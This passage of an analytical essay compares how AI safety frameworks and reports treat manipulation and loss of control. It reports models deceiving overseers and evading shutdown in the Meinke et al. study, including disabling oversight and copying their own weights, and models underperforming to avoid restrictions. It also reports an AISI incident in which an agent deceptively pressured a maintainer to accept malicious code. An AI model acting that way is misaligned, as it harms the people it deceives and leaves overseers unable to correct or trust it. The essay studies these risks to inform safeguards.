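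This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the AI wronged the voters. It is less convincing as an answer to concerns about power, because each voter can decide sensibly while the AI's owner gains influence that nobody gave him. Giving both parties access to equally good systems might help with this, but teaching the AI not to use guilt wouldn't.

A campaign in which every sentence is true may still be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking, the selective presentation of facts, among the ways an AI can change how choices appear. By their account, the Reds' AI could be manipulative if it described every failure of the Blue mayor accurately but never mentioned that crime had fallen by half. But cherry-picking is not one of the eight techniques in the 2026 study. It would have been awkward to count, since the researchers deliberately gave one-sided information to every group,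 including the people with the cards.

Developers worried about an AI talking its way out of confinement would need to test whether it can get a guard to act, by honest or dishonest means. Google DeepMind's threshold was not designed for that.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the consequences of manipulation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An AI that tried and failed to frighten a customer into buying insurance might do process harm without breaking this rule.

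The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet other duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm across the EU). The code names four such risks that every signatory to the chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

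| | Google DeepMind's threshold | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Means of influence | Manipulation | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
| Who manipulates | Somebody who misuses a model | Not specified, though a model must make the manipulation possible |
| Target | People who interact with the model in high-stakes contexts | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Effect | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which could damage democracy or fundamental rights |

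The code covers a broader range of means, naming persuasion alongside deception. It lists influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect as a particular concern, but doesn't limit the risk to such cases. Whether honest persuasion counts depends largely on how "distortion" is interpreted. The Reds' lawyers could argue that accurate facts improved the voters' beliefs, and a regulator could reply that a one-sided selection of facts had distorted them.

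The code is also more specific about targets. Its category of high-stakes decision-makers plainly includes heads of state, the targets who most interested Sotala. We can learn little about such people from the 2026 experiments, because Google DeepMind recruited its participants from online platforms for paid work, and it would be very hard to recruit thousands of senior officials.

The code has a separate entry for loss of control, whose listed causes include misalignment, power-seeking and deception. Deception also appears in the entry on harmful manipulation, but the AI that charmed an engineer into leaving it switched on would fit better under loss of control. Signatories have to consider both risks, so this case is harder to overlook than under Google DeepMind's framework. But the code does not list persuasion as a cause of loss of control, and a company might have one team study deception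 and another study persuasion without asking what a model could do with both.

Signatories have more to do than run a test. For each of the four risks, they must:

1. work out how the model could cause the harm, using outside evidence as well as their own evaluations;
2. estimate how likely and how serious the harm is;
3. decide whether the risk is acceptable, by criteria they have set in advance;
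4. add safeguards if it isn't, and hold back the model if these are not enough;
5. report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and keep watching for serious incidents after release.

OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation for models it offers in Europe, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Google and Anthropic also signed, while Meta refused. The code does not specify how many people a model would have to persuade for the risk to become unacceptable. Companies propose their own criteria, so two signatories could reach different conclusions from the same results.

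### Voters who are language models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 report, defines persuasion and manipulation in a single entry. It describes the risk as AI models causing significant shifts in opinion through dialogue, especially by unfair or hidden means and often against the target's interests. But the laboratory counts any significant shift as a success, so a model that changed somebody's mind with a good argument would score as highly as one that did it with a lie.

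The definition also includes shifts in the opinions of AI models, and the new experiments in the 2026 report have no human targets. In each one, a language model tried to influence another that played a voter. The researchers tested ten persuaders. In an attitude reversal test, the simulated voter moved towards the persuader's side in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, depending on the model. In a voting test, the persuaders succeeded in 65.3% to 94.4% of attempts.

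These rates are less alarming than they look next to the human results, because the attitude test counted any movement in the right direction, whereas Google DeepMind's participants had to cross the midpoint or move half the remaining distance. Language models are also easily led. The laboratory attributes this to training that rewards them for pleasing users, an incentive that a real voter talking to a canvasser doesn't have.

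The two tests rank the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate in the attitude test and the highest in the voting test. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.14. Either ranking is of very little use for judging which models are most dangerous to human voters.

An earlier edition of the report did include human participants. Models talked with them about nine controversial topics and tried to move their opinions in a chosen direction. More capable models were generally more persuasive. Weaker ones more often made people more attached to their original view (a backfire effect).

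Tests on simulated voters may still be useful for studying how one AI could manipulate another, a danger that Bostrom's list did not include. Carlsmith hoped that AI systems would help people detect deception. But if a minister's AI adviser is as easy to sway as a simulated voter, a manipulative AI could influence the minister by manipulating the adviser.

The laboratory tried to make models more resistant to persuasion. It used 9,566 records of human behaviour and had GPT-4o add reasoning that might explain how people resisted. It trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen models on this material, then rewarded them for keeping to positions they strongly held. The smaller model's opinions then shifted roughly 60% less on average, and the larger model's 49% less, with no apparent loss of general ability.

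Like the scoring, this training doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, so a model rewarded for not changing its mind may learn to resist both. An adviser that ignored flattery would be valuable, but it could be dangerous if it also ignored new evidence about a drug's side effects. To detect this problem, the laboratory would have to give its models some arguments that ought to persuade them and check whether they change their minds.

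## The International AI Safety Reports: manipulation under misuse and loss of control

Like the EU's code, the International AI Safety Reports treat manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. The reports also list persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI escape human control, which the code does not do.

The reports began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared summary of the science on AI risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100. Governments nominated an advisory panel for each edition, but the writers decided what to include and did not recommend particular policies.

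### Where manipulation appears

| Chapter | Edition | What the influence does | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 2025 | Shifts political views with fake content | People who misuse AI |
| Influence and manipulation | 2026 | Serves fraud or propaganda, or keeps users engaged | Mostly people who misuse AI, but sometimes nobody intends the harm |
| Loss of control | Both | Helps an AI evade human oversight | The AI, or somebody who directs it to |
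| Risks to human autonomy | 2026 | Weakens people's own judgement as they come to rely on AI | Usually nobody |

The 2025 edition focused mainly on people who use AI to produce fake text, images and videos, for instance to affect an election. Several experiments had found such content as persuasive as human work, but its effect on society was much less clear. Of 99 studies of fake news in one review, only eight had tried to measure direct effects, and these generally found that the fake news reached only limited groups. Some researchers also thought the hard part of a propaganda campaign was getting people to see the content, in which case improving it would make little difference.

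A year later, Bengio and colleagues covered a wider range of harms under the broader heading. They discuss criminals who trick people into sending money, and companion apps that reinforce harmful beliefs because their developers designed them to keep users talking. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, they distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, but they define manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. They include evidence about both because researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

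The two editions define loss of control slightly differently. Under the 2025 definition there is no clear path to regaining control, while under the 2026 definition regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. In the chapters on loss of control, the important targets of manipulation are the people who oversee an AI, not voters or customers.

The 2026 chapter on autonomy is closer to what Barnes feared. It covers chatbots that tell users what they want to hear and companion apps with tens of millions of users. In a footnote to the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues use "passive" loss of control to mean that people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make society's decisions. Passive loss of control doesn't require an AI to deceive its overseers, so the capabilities below mostly concern the active kind.

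### Two lists of capabilities

The 2025 edition lists ten capabilities that, in certain combinations, could let an AI undermine human control. The 2026 edition lists seven.

| Capability | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Acting autonomously, planning, delegating and using tools | Much the same, but adds coping with obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Adds false beliefs about the AI's own objectives and actions |
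| Scheming | Finding ways to achieve goals that involve evading oversight | Replaced by "oversight evasion": getting around or disabling monitoring |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | The same |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, how people can modify it and where it operates | Adds the example of knowing that it is being tested |
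| Persuasion | Persuading "people" to take actions or hold beliefs | Convincing "others" to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making copies or variants of itself and adapting its strategy for doing so | Making or maintaining copies or variants in various circumstances |
| AI development, offensive cyber capabilities, general research | Listed separately | Not listed |

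Theory of mind, persuasion and deception together cover most of what Bostrom put under social manipulation. The 2023 list of nine capabilities had no separate entry for theory of mind, and neither edition of the report has a separate entry for political strategy.

The new wording for deception shows more clearly why the ability matters for loss of control. A model that can convince people of a false historical date has some skill at deception, but overseers have more to fear from one that can convince them it has finished a safety check when it hasn't. The change from "people" to "others" could also extend the definition to deceiving AI systems that monitor other AIs, though Bengio and colleagues don't say they intended this.

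"Oversight evasion" is easier to observe than "scheming", because a tester can see that a model has disabled a monitor without knowing what goal it was pursuing. The three capabilities missing from the 2026 list may still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call the list a selection and discuss cyberattacks and automated AI research elsewhere in the chapter.

The evidence for the seven remaining capabilities is uneven.

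| Capability | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | The length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019 | They still failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to surprises |
| Deception | Told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models lied about what they had done | Fairly simple examples, in laboratories |
| Theory of mind | An outside evaluator found strong advances in OpenAI's o1 (2025 edition) | The 2026 chapter lists the ability but gives no new result for it |
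| Situational awareness | Leading models were starting to recognise tests reliably | Researchers knew little about the causes or how to prevent it |
| Oversight evasion | Some models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would restrict their use | Training against such behaviour reduced it but could also teach models to hide it |
| Persuasion | Human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering | The models were not trying to escape oversight |
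| Autonomous replication | One model copied what researchers presented as its own weights | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it may understate what newer models can do. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They reported that models in the laboratory showed only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviours, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

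Neither edition specifies how persuasive an AI would have to be. Bengio explains that experts don't know which combinations of abilities would be enough, and that this depends on the AI's access to resources and the safeguards around it. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it could be so severe.

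### What the division achieves

Separate chapters make it easier to match safeguards to each risk. A developer can close the account of a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to pensioners, but that wouldn't protect an engineer from a coding assistant that tries to talk them into giving it access to more computers. To address that risk, the developer could limit the assistant's permissions or have another system monitor its reasoning.

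Labelling messages as AI-generated wouldn't help the engineer either, because he already knows they are. It might not even help the pensioners, because Bengio and colleagues report that labels have not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived.

The reasons for doubting the two risks also differ. A propagandist may struggle to reach voters, who will hear competing views anyway, but an AI assistant already has its overseers' attention. An AI that loses track of long tasks may be unable to carry out an escape, while a propagandist can plan the campaign himself and use the AI only to write messages. A reader who applied the doubts about one risk to the other could easily underestimate the danger.

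Training a model to be truthful could help against both risks, but Bengio and colleagues share Carlsmith's worry that such training can reward deception that is harder to detect.

### What it costs

Dividing the subject also puts most of the persuasion experiments in a different chapter from loss of control. The 2026 edition lists seven in a table in the chapter mainly about misuse, although at least one is very relevant to oversight. In that study, 108 people with a financial incentive worked for half an hour with about 40,000 words of documents, and AI influence raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. If an AI could do this to the people who review its work, they might approve something dangerous.

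Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence on manipulation is relevant to other risks, and they refer readers to the chapter on loss of control. But that chapter includes persuasion in its list of capabilities with little information about how strong it is. That September, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) again treated persuasion as a threat to people's control over AI.

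The 2026 edition also cites one study in its chapters on both risks. Meinke and colleagues (2024) told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that people planned to shut it down and replace it. When someone posing as management asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, it gave an evasive answer. In another exchange, it claimed to be the replacement model. The chapter on manipulation uses this as an example of persuasive content, while the chapter on loss of control cites the study's finding that models disabled simulated oversight and copied what appeared to be their own weights.

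Both uses are reasonable, but they are not independent findings. An experiment with such a forceful instruction also can't show whether the model would have misled anyone without it.

This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. A fraudster already wants to deceive people, so he only needs an AI that is good at it and willing to obey. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI would need three things to escape control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. A persuasion experiment in which researchers tell the AI what to argue for is evidence only about capability.

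Both editions include the possibility that someone might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. This would be misuse as much as loss of control, and the AI's propensity to do so would come from its instructions. But most of the concern is about AIs that might do this without being instructed to.

The 2025 edition also discusses a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour. Most goals are harder to achieve reliably if an overseer can interfere, so an AI pursuing almost any goal has some reason to avoid interference. One researcher illustrated this with an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Mathematical models support the argument, but Bengio points out that some important ones assume, for simplicity, that an AI is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. Real training may make some lessons far more likely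 than others. Researchers also can't directly observe what goals a model has, if it has any.

Like Carlsmith, Bengio considers that a model might behave well only when people are watching, and compares this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home. At the time, there was little evidence about how likely this was.

### Manipulation that nobody requested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across more direct evidence in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, it ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

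Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind. Some of the behaviour was aimed at other AI systems rather than people.

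In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, using deception to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. The public can't get the models in this configuration. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But the mistake can't fully explain the results, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

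Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, so the incident is better evidence about propensity than Meinke and colleagues' experiment. However, the testers had given it the goal of solving the challenge, and it used deception to pursue that goal. AISI also wrote in its technical paper, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person, though the maintainer would have faced the same pressure.

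The incident fits neither category well. It wasn't misuse, because the testers had no harmful purpose and didn't ask for manipulation. AISI also didn't lose control in the 2026 edition's sense. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert on 28 July. The agents also didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. A developer who tested only how well a model helps propagandists and whether it tries to escape could miss a model that manipulates outsiders to finish an ordinary task.

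The failed attempt shows that a model may manipulate someone without being told to, but it is very little evidence of how good the model is at manipulation. A model that succeeded in 60% of such attempts would fail a single attempt 40% of the time, and a model that could never succeed would fail it too. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert. But even if the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have influenced only one decision about one project, which is far from a decisive strategic advantage. To learn whether a model could escape human control by persuading people, researchers would have to test it many times on people like the engineers who decide what access an AI gets.
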